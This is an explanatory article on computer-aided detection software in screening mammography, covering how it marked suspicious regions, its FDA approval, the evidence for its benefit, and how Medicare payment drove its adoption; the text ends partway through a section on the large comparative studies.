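# Computer-aided detection in screening mammography and what it shows about assistive diagnostic software

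## What was mammography CAD, and what was the radiologist meant to do with it?

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was software that searched mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for spots that might be cancer and marked each one with a small symbol. A radiologist then looked at the marked spots and decided whether any of them mattered. The software made no decisions about patients. In the United States, CAD products needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approved the first one, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology of California, on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Within about a decade, most American breast screening used CAD. These products came before deep learning, the technique behind today's image-reading AI, and a person can follow how they worked step by step.

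### Screening and its measures

Screening means X-raying women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are easier to treat. A technologist compresses each breast and takes two views, one from above and one at a slant from the side, making four images in a standard examination. A reader, usually a radiologist and in Britain sometimes a trained radiographer, examines the images. If nothing looks wrong, the woman returns for her next routine screen. If something does, the reader recalls her for more X-ray views, often an ultrasound scan, and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a laboratory to examine. Most recalled women do not have cancer. False alarms are common even at the biopsy stage. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of biopsies for calcium specks in which only 36.5% contained malignant tissue.

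Cancer is rare among screened women. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, a study of American radiologists, reports that the median physician found 4.4 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, and the middle 80% found between 2.4 and 7.0.

The table below follows 1,000 women through a reading without CAD and assumes that five of them have cancer. It also assumes that the reader finds about 80% of cancers, the unaided rate given in Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, and correctly clears 90.2% of healthy women. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) quotes the second figure from a large American study led by Joshua Fenton.

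| | Read as positive (recalled) | Read as negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Women without cancer | 97 | 898 | 995 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the reader called positive, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the reader called negative, here 898 of 995, or about 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer, here 4 of 101, or about 4%. Because so few women have cancer, a reader can be right about nine in ten healthy women and still be wrong about 24 of every 25 women they recall. The recall rate in the table is 10.1%, and the cancer detection rate is 4 per 1,000.

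Studies differ in what they count as a positive reading. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, which covers Taiwan's programme, distinguishes the predictive values of the first assessment, of recommended biopsies and of biopsies that took place. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which of these each one reports.

When the reader clears the mammogram of the one woman with cancer, nobody knows at the time that she has it. She enters the statistics only if a doctor diagnoses her later, and the Taiwanese researchers, like many others, counted diagnoses within 12 months. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram once someone knows where to look, but others are not, so an interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake.

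Screening statistics usually count ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) as cancer. DCIS consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and it may never become invasive. If screening finds more DCIS, the detection rate can therefore rise even if it finds no more invasive cancers.

Readers also differ in how suspicious a mammogram must look before they recall the woman for more tests. According to *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening on the Performance of Breast Cancer*, European guidelines aim for a recall rate of 5%, while the American College of Radiology recommends 5% to 12%. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance and provide recommendations* reports that reading units in the Netherlands recalled a median of 4.9% of women at their first screen in 2010, and that 13.3% of those recalls were cancer. If two readers are equally good at telling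 cancer from normal tissue, the one who recalls fewer women will have higher specificity but lower sensitivity.

The AUC, or area under the curve, avoids this problem. Suppose a reader scores each mammogram for suspicion instead of answering yes or no. Each cut-off on that score gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate (one minus specificity). Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every cut-off gives a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A reader who only answers yes or no has a single point on the graph. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 for the reader in the table.

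### What readers look for, and why they miss it

*Image analysis in medical imaging* describes the two main groups of mammographic signs of cancer, microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are bright specks of calcium, typically a few tenths of a millimetre across or smaller, that tend to occur in clusters. They are the main way of finding DCIS. Masses are larger patches, often with a vague outline and strands of tissue radiating from them. They are hard to see because they are about as opaque to X-rays as the normal tissue around them. Radiologists also look for architectural distortion, where tissue seems pulled out of shape with no clear lump, and CAD makers grouped this with the masses.

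Dense breast tissue makes cancer harder to detect on a mammogram. Nover and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87% in women with extremely fatty breasts and 62.9% in women with extremely dense ones.

CAD was meant to help with cancers that are missed because the radiologist's eye passes over them. Hologic, which took over the ImageChecker, told customers in *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008) that half of undetected cancers are due to "observational oversights", and that experience offers little protection against them. In the remaining cases, presumably, the radiologist either saw something and judged it harmless or had nothing visible to find. The one-half figure is weak evidence because it comes from a manufacturer with a product to sell, but the claim does show what problem the product was for.

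An older way to avoid overlooking abnormalities is to have a second person read each mammogram. Many European programmes use this practice, called double reading. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, a rival product, reported that double reading raised sensitivity by 5% to 15% but was uncommon. Most American radiologists read alone. CAD offered them a substitute for the second reader, and *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* calls CAD a "second pair of eyes".

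### How the software turned a film into marks

In the late 1990s mammograms were sheets of film, so an operator first digitised them by feeding them into a laser scanner. The ImageChecker then showed its marks on a video display. Second Look, from CADx Medical Systems, printed small copies of the images on paper with the marks drawn in.

Digital mammography later made it unnecessary to scan film. iCAD, a later maker of Second Look, adapted the software to one manufacturer's digital images so that it first converted them to resemble scanned film. The algorithm had been trained on scanned film and, according to iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), had not been retrained on the new images.

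The software then ran two searches in parallel. To find calcifications, Second Look used a filter to intensify small bright spots, separated each spot from its background by comparing it with the local brightness, and examined its shape. It kept the spots typical of malignancy and grouped them into clusters. In the version that the FDA approved in 2002, a cluster needed more than three spots, each within 3 millimetres of another. The ImageChecker usually required at least three spots, each 0.15 millimetres or larger and within 3 millimetres of another.

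To search for masses, Second Look reduced the image to a coarser resolution of 700 microns, filtered it so that bright, roughly round regions stood out, and compared the size and shape of those regions with reference values. The ImageChecker also searched for lines radiating from a common centre, since some cancers produce this pattern with hardly any lump in the middle.

The software computed features for each candidate that the two searches produced. A feature is a number that describes one visible property, and engineers had mostly chosen the properties based on what radiologists already knew about cancer. For a cluster of specks, the ImageChecker used more than a dozen features, including contrast, shape and size. For a mass, one feature was spiculation, the degree to which lines radiate from it. The software calculated spiculation from the number of pixels on lines that pointed to a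 common origin inside the suspected lesion.

A classifier then combined the features to rank the regions by likelihood of cancer, using a database of known cases. To find individual calcium specks, the ImageChecker used an artificial neural network rather than a hand-designed method. The network came from more than ten years of research at the University of Chicago, and R2 had tuned it on its own collection of images. Overall, the ImageChecker still followed the usual CAD method of outlining a region, measuring it and classifying the measurements.

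In the last stage of analysis, the software considered all four images together. It gave more weight to a suspicious region that appeared in both views of the same breast or had no counterpart in the other breast. On a standard four-view examination, the ImageChecker showed at most eight marks for calcifications and four for masses, so a region could go unmarked because others ranked higher. It used triangles to mark calcifications, asterisks for masses and pointed crosses where the two coincided.

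This method worked better for calcifications, which stand out sharply from their background, than for masses. Muralidhar and colleagues describe a study by Robyn Birdwell and others of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The ImageChecker marked 30 of the 35 that appeared as calcifications (86%) and 58 of the 80 that appeared as masses (73%). Masses made up 70% of the missed cancers, so the software was weaker where radiologists needed more help.

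### The threshold

A threshold determined how many of the ranked regions the software marked. Hologic offered a choice of three thresholds, which it tested on 1,355 biopsy-confirmed cancers and 445 normal examinations.

| Setting | Cancers marked | False marks per normal examination | Normal examinations with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, fewest marks | 88% | 1.0 | 48.3% |
| 1, intermediate | 91% | 1.5 | 35.1% |
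| 2, most sensitive | 93% | 2.0 | 24.5% |

Clinics could choose the sensitivity setting for masses and calcifications separately. The default was the intermediate setting for masses and the most sensitive one for calcifications.

The table makes the trade-off between settings look milder than it is in a screening clinic. Moving from setting 0 to setting 2 marks five more of every 100 cancers. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, that is one more marked cancer for every 4,000 women screened, along with about 4,000 more false marks. The radiologist may well have seen that one cancer already. At the intermediate setting, the software would make roughly 1,500 false marks and mark between four and five cancers among the 1,000 women in the earlier table. iCAD told users of its own product that 99.6% of all marks would fall on normal tissue or benign findings.

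These percentages describe the software working alone, so a high one does not mean that a radiologist using the software finds more cancer. iCAD said that its own test could not predict any change in radiologists' detection rates.

### Detection and diagnosis

A CAD mark was meant to draw the radiologist's attention to an area of the mammogram, not to indicate that the area was probably cancer. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, distinguishes computer-assisted detection, which directs attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities, from computer-assisted diagnosis, which is a separate class of device. QuantX, a diagnosis device that the FDA approved in 2017 for magnetic resonance images of the breast, gives the radiologist an estimated probability that a lesion is malignant (*Applying artificial intelligence technology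 to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*).

"CAD" has stood for both computer-aided detection and computer-aided diagnosis, which has caused some confusion. Hologic, the maker of the ImageChecker, calls it "a detection aid, not an interpretative aid" in its *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* and directs radiologists to base their interpretation only on the original images. Nover and colleagues nevertheless write that the ImageChecker combined detection and diagnosis.

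The line between detection and judgement was less clear within the algorithm, which had to rank regions by likelihood of cancer to decide what to mark. Ordinary marks did not show this ranking, so a region that barely passed the threshold looked the same on screen as one that passed it easily. Hologic later added an option to show some of this information, with larger marks for higher-ranked regions and a score from 0 to 100. It cautioned that the score was not linearly related to the probability of malignancy.

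### The procedure on the label

Both manufacturers wanted radiologists to use CAD as a second reader. The ImageChecker's 1998 approval covers drawing attention to regions "after the initial reading has been completed", and iCAD described five steps. The radiologist reviews the patient's history and reads the mammogram with the marks switched off, then makes an initial interpretation, including whether the woman needs further tests. They display the marks only after this, re-examine any marked places on the mammogram, and make a final decision.

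The alternative is concurrent use, in which the marks are visible from the start. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect a reader's performance. A reader who searches the whole image before seeing the marks forms an opinion independently of the software, but with concurrent use that independent search may never happen.

In *Second Look*, a plain-language page from June 2002, the FDA also told radiologists not to let the absence of a software mark discourage them from following up a suspicious area. This advice had a good technical basis. Neither product was designed to detect skin thickening, a retracted nipple or changes since an earlier mammogram, all of which can matter to a radiologist, so radiologists had to find these signs without the software's help.

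iCAD's instructions on how much a mark should count were not entirely consistent. In one place the company wrote that the presence or absence of a mark should not influence the diagnostic decision "in any manner". In another it listed the marks, beside the mammogram and the clinical information, among the things on which radiologists base decisions about further tests. The most sensible reading is probably that a mark may send the eye back to a spot, after which the appearance of the spot should settle the matter. That asks a good deal of a person, who has to let a mark steer their attention and give it no weight as evidence. In practice readers did not always follow the procedure.

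### Two assumptions about the reader

CAD was expected to be safe partly because marks were assumed only to add to the cancers found. The reader decides whom to recall before seeing any marks, and may not cancel a recall because of a mark or the lack of one. The final list of recalled women is therefore the original list plus any women added because of the marks. On this reasoning, the FDA concluded in 2002 that Second Look, "when used as labeled", would not raise the potential for missed lesions above that of unaided reading.

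A short formula captures the expected benefit. Let *s* be the reader's unaided sensitivity, *m* the share of the reader's missed cancers that the software marks, and *a* the share of those marks on which the reader acts. Then:

sensitivity with CAD = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m* × *a*

The result of this expression can't be lower than *s*. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) did the equivalent calculation in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, with data from a British trial of the ImageChecker in which 50 readers judged the same 60 cancers with and without marks. Without marks, the readers got 741 of 2,994 decisions about cancers wrong, a sensitivity of 75.3%. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741 cases, so *m* was 42%. If readers acted on every correct mark and still recalled every cancer they would have recalled without marks, sensitivity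 would rise to 85.7%. Alberdi and colleagues called these assumptions optimistic. The trial found no statistically significant change.

The second assumption is that the radiologist will discard the false marks. Hologic told customers that radiologists generally recognise a false mark when they look again. Muralidhar and colleagues argued that radiologists dismiss such marks quickly and easily, without harming the patient.

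A reader using CAD had little room for error in dismissing false marks. The unaided reader in the table of 1,000 women missed one cancer and cleared 898 healthy women. With the British figure for *m*, and a reader who acts on every correct mark, CAD would lead to one more detected cancer for about every 2,400 women screened. If false marks led the reader to recall just 1% of the healthy women they had cleared, there would be about 21 needless recalls for each added cancer. Ordinary reading in the table already produces 24 needless recalls per cancer, so at 1% the extra recalls would be about as productive as the usual ones. At 3%, there would be more than 60 needless recalls for each added cancer. These figures are rough because the British trial used a selected set of cases. Nover and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks. At that rate, they would still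 accept 39 of 1,500 marks, and the percentage alone does not show how many of those were on women the reader would have recalled anyway.

The FDA expected some false marks to cause harm. On its 2002 page for the public, it acknowledged that Second Look increased the need for extra X-ray views, ultrasound examinations and biopsies, and said medical staff accepted this because they also found more cancers. Hologic liked to compare CAD to a spellchecker, which flags a word and leaves the writer to decide. But a radiologist who doubts a mark has no equivalent of a dictionary to check. They have only the same image they cleared a minute earlier, and must recall the woman to find out for certain.

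## How did CAD win approval and spread?

R2 Technology was founded in 1993 to sell software from the University of Chicago. It applied for approval of the ImageChecker on 16 December 1997, and the FDA granted it a little over six months later. By mid-1998 R2 had placed about six machines in Europe, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Ten years later, American radiologists used CAD on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms billed to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. There was little evidence that CAD helped patients when the FDA approved it, and only a little more when Congress required Medicare to pay for it.

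### The evidence at approval

The FDA's outside radiology advisers unanimously endorsed the ImageChecker. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports that William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, said at their meeting that the device could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying. In its public announcement, the FDA (1998) gave a more modest figure for cancers, saying that radiologists using the device went from finding approximately 80 of every 100 to almost 88. R2 had run the studies itself, on more than 40,000 mammograms.

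The FDA's figure of 88 cancers in 100 may have been calculated rather than measured by watching radiologists at work. The FDA estimated in the same announcement that radiologists miss about 20 cancers in 100, and that they simply overlook half of those 20. R2 said its software detected up to 85% of overlooked cancers. If the software marks about eight of the ten overlooked cancers, and the radiologist acts on every one of those marks, the total rises from 80 to 88. The match doesn't prove that the FDA calculated its figure this way, but the main study published in the next two years used similar reasoning.

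In February 1999, when the device was already on sale, the FDA approved the protocol for a further study of it, according to the approval record *P970058 S003*.

Radiologists had to decide whether the machine was worth its list price of $179,500. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the machine was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

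### Counting the cancers the software would have marked

Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 1,083 cancers that screening had found at 13 facilities. For 427 of them, they also had the woman's previous screening mammogram, which a radiologist had cleared. On 286 of those earlier mammograms (67%), something was visible at the site of the cancer to someone who knew where to look. Panels of radiologists then read these 286 without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 warranted recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115 (77%).

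Warren Burhenne and colleagues counted 427 cancers as found and 115 as missed, which gives the original radiologists a sensitivity of 79%. CAD marked 89 of the missed cancers. If those marks had led radiologists to detect all 89, sensitivity would have been 95%. The team concluded that CAD could have cut the rate of missed cancers by 77%.

The 77% gain is only potential. In the formula from the previous section, the study estimates *m*, the share of missed cancers that the software marks. It does not estimate *a*, the share of correct marks on which a reader acts, because no radiologist read the 115 films with the marks showing and decided whether to recall the woman. The gain is 77% only if *a* is 1. In a clinic, a radiologist would see each of those 89 marks among a much larger number of false ones.

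The sample also left out interval cancers, which may grow faster and are among the misses that matter most, because every cancer in it was found at a later screen. Robyn Birdwell's analysis of 115 missed cancers, the source of the earlier figures for calcifications and masses, appears to use the same cases, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

Warren Burhenne and colleagues followed 14 working radiologists before and after their clinics installed CAD. The radiologists' recall rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, which the researchers took as a sign that CAD would find extra cancers without extra recalls. This is weak evidence, because the recall rate would stay steady whether radiologists used CAD perfectly or ignored every mark. Radiologists miss roughly one cancer per 1,000 women screened, so even a perfect user of CAD would add only about one recall per 1,000, too few to show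 up in the recall rate. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing how many cancers the 14 radiologists found with and without CAD. The study instead combined a marking rate from one set of films with a recall rate from another.

R2 publicised the study as soon as it appeared. Its announcement, which AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) carried, stressed that the cancers came from a pool of nearly 300,000 screening mammograms. (AuntMinnie is a news site for radiologists.)

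### A year of screening in Texas

The first well-known test on live patients came from a breast centre in Plano, Texas. Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women over about a year. They used CAD as a second reader and recorded their decisions before and after seeing the marks. The results that Freer and Ulissey published in September 2001 were good:

| | Before seeing the marks | After seeing the marks |
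|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Cancers found | (baseline) | 19.5% more |
| Share of cancers at an early stage (0 or I) | 73% | 78% |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 38% | 38% |

These percentages are consistent with a rise from 41 cancers to 49, and they imply that all eight additional cancers were early-stage, a group that includes DCIS (stage 0). The higher recall rate means about 154 more women were recalled, or 19 for each additional cancer. Unaided reading had produced about 20 recalls per cancer, so the extra recalls found cancer at about the same rate. On these numbers, the benefit of CAD justified the extra recalls, and the two radiologists reasonably concluded that it found more early cancers without an undue effect on recalls.

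But eight is a small number. Allowing only for chance variation, the true average could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 extra cancers in a year like that one, a gain of 8% to 38%.

The comparison has a more basic problem. The "before" column is supposed to show what a radiologist achieves without CAD, but these radiologists knew that the marks were coming. They may have searched a little less carefully, or waited to see whether the software marked a doubtful spot. If Freer and Ulissey would have found four of the eight extra cancers with no software at all, the real gain would be from 45 to 49, or 9%, less than half the published figure. The bias could also run the other way, since radiologists who know that a study is recording their first reading may try harder to outperform the software. We can't tell from the study's design which happened. A better test would compare these readings with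 those of radiologists who had no CAD.

The design also made it very hard to show that CAD harmed detection. If radiologists did worse on the first reading because they knew the software would help later, cancers they missed and then found through a mark would count as gains, while cancers the software also failed to mark would not appear as losses.

### How Medicare came to pay

Congress had acted before Freer and Ulissey published. It passed the Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act on 15 December 2000, as part of a larger spending bill, and the president signed it on 21 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid, SCHIP, and Other Health Provisions in H.R. 5661*. Section 104 added $15 to the payment for a mammogram when a clinic converted the film to a digital image and analysed it with "software to identify possible problem areas".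 AuntMinnie noted in *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* that the ImageChecker was then the only qualifying product on the market.

The American College of Radiology objected to the provision, even though its members stood to receive the money. It warned that the provision could appear to let companies' interests, "rather than scientific study", decide what care was appropriate. The college wanted higher payment for ordinary mammography, which it said clinics were providing at a loss.

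In a 2010 study of CAD's spread, described in Health Imaging's *AIM*, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined why Congress stepped in instead of leaving the decision to Medicare's officials. Manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to their early marketing and lobbied for it. Fenton and colleagues thought members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance in breast screening. Congress had closed its office for assessing technology in 1995, so it had no independent body of its own to ask about the evidence.

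Medicare began paying extra for CAD on 1 April 2001. *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), issued by the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, capped the extra payment at $15. For a screening mammogram with CAD, Medicare paid the lowest of the clinic's actual charge, the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts, and the national limit for screening ($69.23) plus $15. AuntMinnie put the average diagnostic rate at about $81, so a clinic paid at that rate would have received only about $12 extra.

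In January 2002 CAD got its own billing code, billed in addition to the mammogram code, and Medicare raised the payment to $17.74. Of this, $14.48 covered equipment and running costs and $3.26 covered the radiologist's work, according to a technology review that AuntMinnie published that March. The total rose to $19.13 on 1 March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

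Accounts of CAD give different dates for the start of payment because it was introduced in steps. The law dates from 2000, the first payments from 2001, and the higher rate with its own code from 2002. Even specialists mix up these dates. Fenton, Zhu and colleagues (2012), for example, write in *External Validation of Medicare Claims Codes for Digital Mammography and Computer-Aided Detection* that Congress extended coverage in 2001.

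### How many mammograms, and how many clinics

CAD had been on sale for nearly three years when payment began, but few clinics used it. Fenton's group estimated its share of Medicare screening in 2001 at 3.5% to 4.8%, depending on the sample. Its use then grew quickly, but the published percentages measure different things.

Two of the estimates come from news reports of the group's research. Health Imaging covered the 2010 study, and The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* covered a later letter about costs. For their 2012 study, Fenton, Zhu and colleagues checked the accuracy of Medicare bills against mammography registry records in four states, and found that the billing codes correctly identified 96.6% of the mammograms read with CAD. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*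 (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) counted claims across all of traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service separately.

John Keen, a radiologist in Chicago, surveyed clinics instead of counting mammograms. According to HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017), his team telephoned a random sample of 400 of about 8,500 certified facilities to ask whether they had digital mammography and CAD. In the last round, the team checked websites before calling.

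| Source | What the percentage counts | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Imaging, on Fenton's 2010 study | Screening of Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89 | 4.8% in 2001 | 26.9% in 2003 |
| The ASCO Post, on Fenton's cost letter | Medicare screening mammograms | 3.5% in 2001 | 79.7% in 2009 |
| Fenton and colleagues | Medicare mammograms in four states, mostly screening | 27.8% in 2003 | 56.7% in 2006 |
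| Rao and colleagues | All screening mammograms in traditional Medicare | 39% in 2004 | 74% in 2008 |
| HospiMedica, on Keen's survey | Facilities with digital mammography | 91.4% in 2008 | 92.3% in 2016 |

The 2008 figures of 74% and 91.4% are compatible. Keen's percentage leaves out clinics that still used only film, and in 2007 only 29% of facilities had a digital machine. It also counts small and large clinics equally, and counts a clinic with CAD in full even if its radiologists don't use it for every woman. The 92.3% for 2016 is therefore the share of digital facilities that used CAD, not the share of American mammograms on which radiologists used it.

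CAD also spread beyond screening to diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding. Rao and colleagues found that half of Medicare's diagnostic mammograms in 2008 used CAD.

### Why clinics bought it

The timing suggests that Medicare payment drove the spread of CAD. The product, its FDA approval and radiologists' fear of missing a cancer were the same in 2000 as in 2001, but use grew rapidly only once Medicare paid for it. Freer made a similar point in 2002, when he told AuntMinnie that CAD was right for every centre but had not necessarily been affordable until then.

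The same article reports that Freer's centre had bought two systems, at list prices of $180,000 to $200,000 each, and read at least 100 mammograms a day. If every insurer paid Medicare's rate of $17.74 per mammogram, that volume would bring in about $440,000 over a year of 250 working days, more than the list price of both systems. Users said that CAD added only 7 to 18 seconds to the radiologist's reading time. Small clinics had less to gain, since vendors and users put the break-even point at 15 to 20 mammograms a day, and Freer thought that most American facilities did fewer.

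Clinics were also paid too little for mammography itself. Medicare paid about $68 for an ordinary screening mammogram in early 2001, and a survey of mammography centres found that payments would have to triple to cover costs, according to AuntMinnie's *Harkin will introduce bill to raise screening mammography payments*. An extra $17.74 was about a quarter of that payment.

But in the same months, Freer and Ulissey's results came out (September 2001) and two competitors to R2 won approval. Nobody tested the fee by paying it in some regions and not others, so the rise after 2001 can't all be attributed to it. Rao and colleagues found that private offices used CAD on 81% of screening mammograms in 2008 and hospitals on 70%, a smaller gap than one might expect if profit were the only motive. They attributed the growth to radiologists' wish to find more cancers.

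Digital mammography, the other obvious explanation, came too late to account for CAD's early growth, although it removed the work of feeding films into a scanner, which took four to six minutes per examination. In the four states that Fenton and colleagues studied, CAD was used on 27.8% of mammograms in 2003, when only 8.3% were digital. Even if radiologists had used CAD on every digital mammogram, about 70% of its use that year would have been on film. The same calculation for 2006 gives at least 59%. These figures are approximate because the records on CAD covered only about three-quarters of the sample. Until about 2004, Medicare's rules also discouraged clinics from using CAD with digital mammography, because a clinic could not collect the extra payments for both on the same examination.

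Digital machines mattered more in the later years. The share of certified facilities with one grew from 29% in 2007 to 82% in 2012, and Keen's survey suggests that about nine in ten digital facilities used CAD throughout that period. Most plausibly, payment raised CAD use from almost nothing to about half of Medicare screening, mostly on film, and the replacement of film then helped make it nearly universal.

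Fear of missing a cancer probably helped too, but the evidence for it is mostly remarks by people with a stake in CAD. Peter Shile, a radiologist in Illinois, told AuntMinnie in 2002 that reading without CAD would become harder and harder to justify, like reading film without a magnifying glass. Lawsuits were a growing worry in the field at the time. Michele Royston, who managed a small clinic in New Jersey, said that women were demanding CAD, but her clinic had a financial interest in it because it charged $39 to those whose insurance did not cover it. Fear cannot explain why so few clinics used CAD before 2001, but it better explains why they kept it after large studies had failed to find a benefit. Keen suggested that a court might treat CAD as the standard of care, which would make clinics nervous about switching it off.

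Radiology Business reports that Keen gave other explanations for CAD's persistence in his paper. Radiologists believe that CAD helps them find microcalcifications, and they may not know of the unfavourable studies or may not accept them. They also disagree about whether finding more DCIS is a benefit.

Much of the marketing was aimed at getting payment, so the two are difficult to separate. R2 also had a powerful partner in GE Medical Systems, the imaging arm of General Electric, which was the main investor in R2's $11 million funding round in May 1998. GE Medical Systems had agreed to package the ImageChecker with its own digital mammography machines, which would have put CAD in front of buyers who were looking only for a mammography machine.

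### Britain asked a different question

British researchers tested CAD seriously, but the national screening programme did not adopt it widely. Two people normally read each mammogram in the programme, so CAD had to be judged against a human second reader. In the United States, there was usually no second reader.

The early British trial with 50 readers, described in the previous section, found no significant change when readers used the ImageChecker. A later and much larger trial, CADET II, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Its report, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. This was fairly encouraging for the manufacturers, and such a result would have been more than enough to sell machines in the United States.

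British screening units received no extra fee for using CAD, so they could recover its cost only by saving readers' time. In *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) used the trial's data to compare the cost per cancer detected over seven years with two readers and with one reader using CAD. They calculated this separately for large, average and small units, because a small unit spreads the price of the equipment over fewer women. They concluded that CAD was unlikely to be a cost-effective replacement for the second reader.

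The contrast with Britain fits the view that payment drove American adoption of CAD, but it doesn't isolate payment as the cause. Britain also had less to gain from CAD because it already used two readers.

### What Medicare spent

For 2003, Fenton and colleagues multiplied the number of Medicare screening mammograms read with CAD by the fee of $19.13 and arrived at about $19.5 million, according to Health Imaging. Later estimates are larger and do not agree with each other. Fenton's cost letter put the total for 2001 to 2009 at about $279 million, as The ASCO Post reports:

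| Item | Medicare cost, 2001 to 2009 |
|---|---|
| Fees for CAD itself | $163.4 million |
| Further tests and procedures attributed to CAD | $53.8 million |
| Treatment of DCIS attributed to CAD | $61.7 million |

The letter also estimated that CAD would cost Medicare more than $67 million a year if radiologists used it for every screening mammogram, adding about 7% to a screening bill of roughly $1 billion. The table's second and third items are less certain than the first because they depend on an estimate of how many tests and diagnoses would not have happened without CAD.

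An earlier report in The ASCO Post cites direct costs to Medicare of more than $100 million a year. The claims that Rao and colleagues counted make this plausible. Medicare enrollees had about 5.15 million screening and diagnostic mammograms with CAD in 2008. At $19.13 per examination, CAD would have cost $98.5 million. CAD for the screening examinations alone would have cost $82 million, which is more than the letter's estimate of $67 million for universal use, even though that estimate includes follow-up tests and treatment. The letter's estimate must have been based on a lower fee or fewer examinations.

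These are costs to Medicare, whose enrollees receive only about a third of American screening mammograms. If other insurers paid similar rates, the national fees would have been about three times as high.

### The end of the separate fee

In 2017, payment for CAD became part of the mammography fee instead of a separate payment, and Medicare continued to cover it. AuntMinnie's *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017* explains that the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, deleted the two codes for CAD and wrote new mammography codes that cover the examination "including CAD when performed".

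Medicare kept its own older mammography codes for 2017 because its computers were not ready for the new ones, according to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23 2017* (2017). It adopted the new codes on 1 January 2018, so some accounts date the change to 2017 and others to 2018. Nevada Medicaid's *Web Announcement 1627* (2018), a notice to clinics, lists the old and new codes side by side, and the descriptions of both include CAD "when performed".

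The association made the change because doctors were billing mammography and CAD together at least 75% of the time, its threshold for combining two services, according to CPT Assistant's *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017). The decision did not depend on whether CAD worked. From then on, a clinic received the same fee whether or not it used CAD, but a clinic that already owned the software saved little by switching it off.

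## What did the large studies find?

Every radiologist in Freer and Ulissey's Texas study had CAD available. Other studies compared readings with and without CAD, and included many more women. Five of these, published between 2004 and 2015, matter most. None found a clear gain in the number of invasive cancers detected. Their results on false alarms differed. Recalls rose in the studies that Joshua Fenton's group published in 2007 and 2011, but not in the 2015 study, which covered digital mammograms.

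### How the researchers made the comparison

David Gur and colleagues published the earliest of the five studies in 2004. It covered one academic practice, where 24 radiologists read 115,571 screening mammograms, about half of them with CAD.

In a 2007 study, Fenton's group examined CAD in ordinary clinics. The National Cancer Institute's *Mammogram Study Evaluates Computer-Aided Detection* describes the study as the first large-scale test of how well CAD worked in the clinic. The group used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. This link allowed them to calculate sensitivity, which earlier studies of CAD in practice lacked the follow-up to do.

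The 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002, but only 31,186 of them, or 7%, were read with CAD. Of those, 156 were from women with cancer. Seven clinics installed the software, in every case the ImageChecker, and used it for 18 months on average. Fenton's team estimated that reliably measuring an effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

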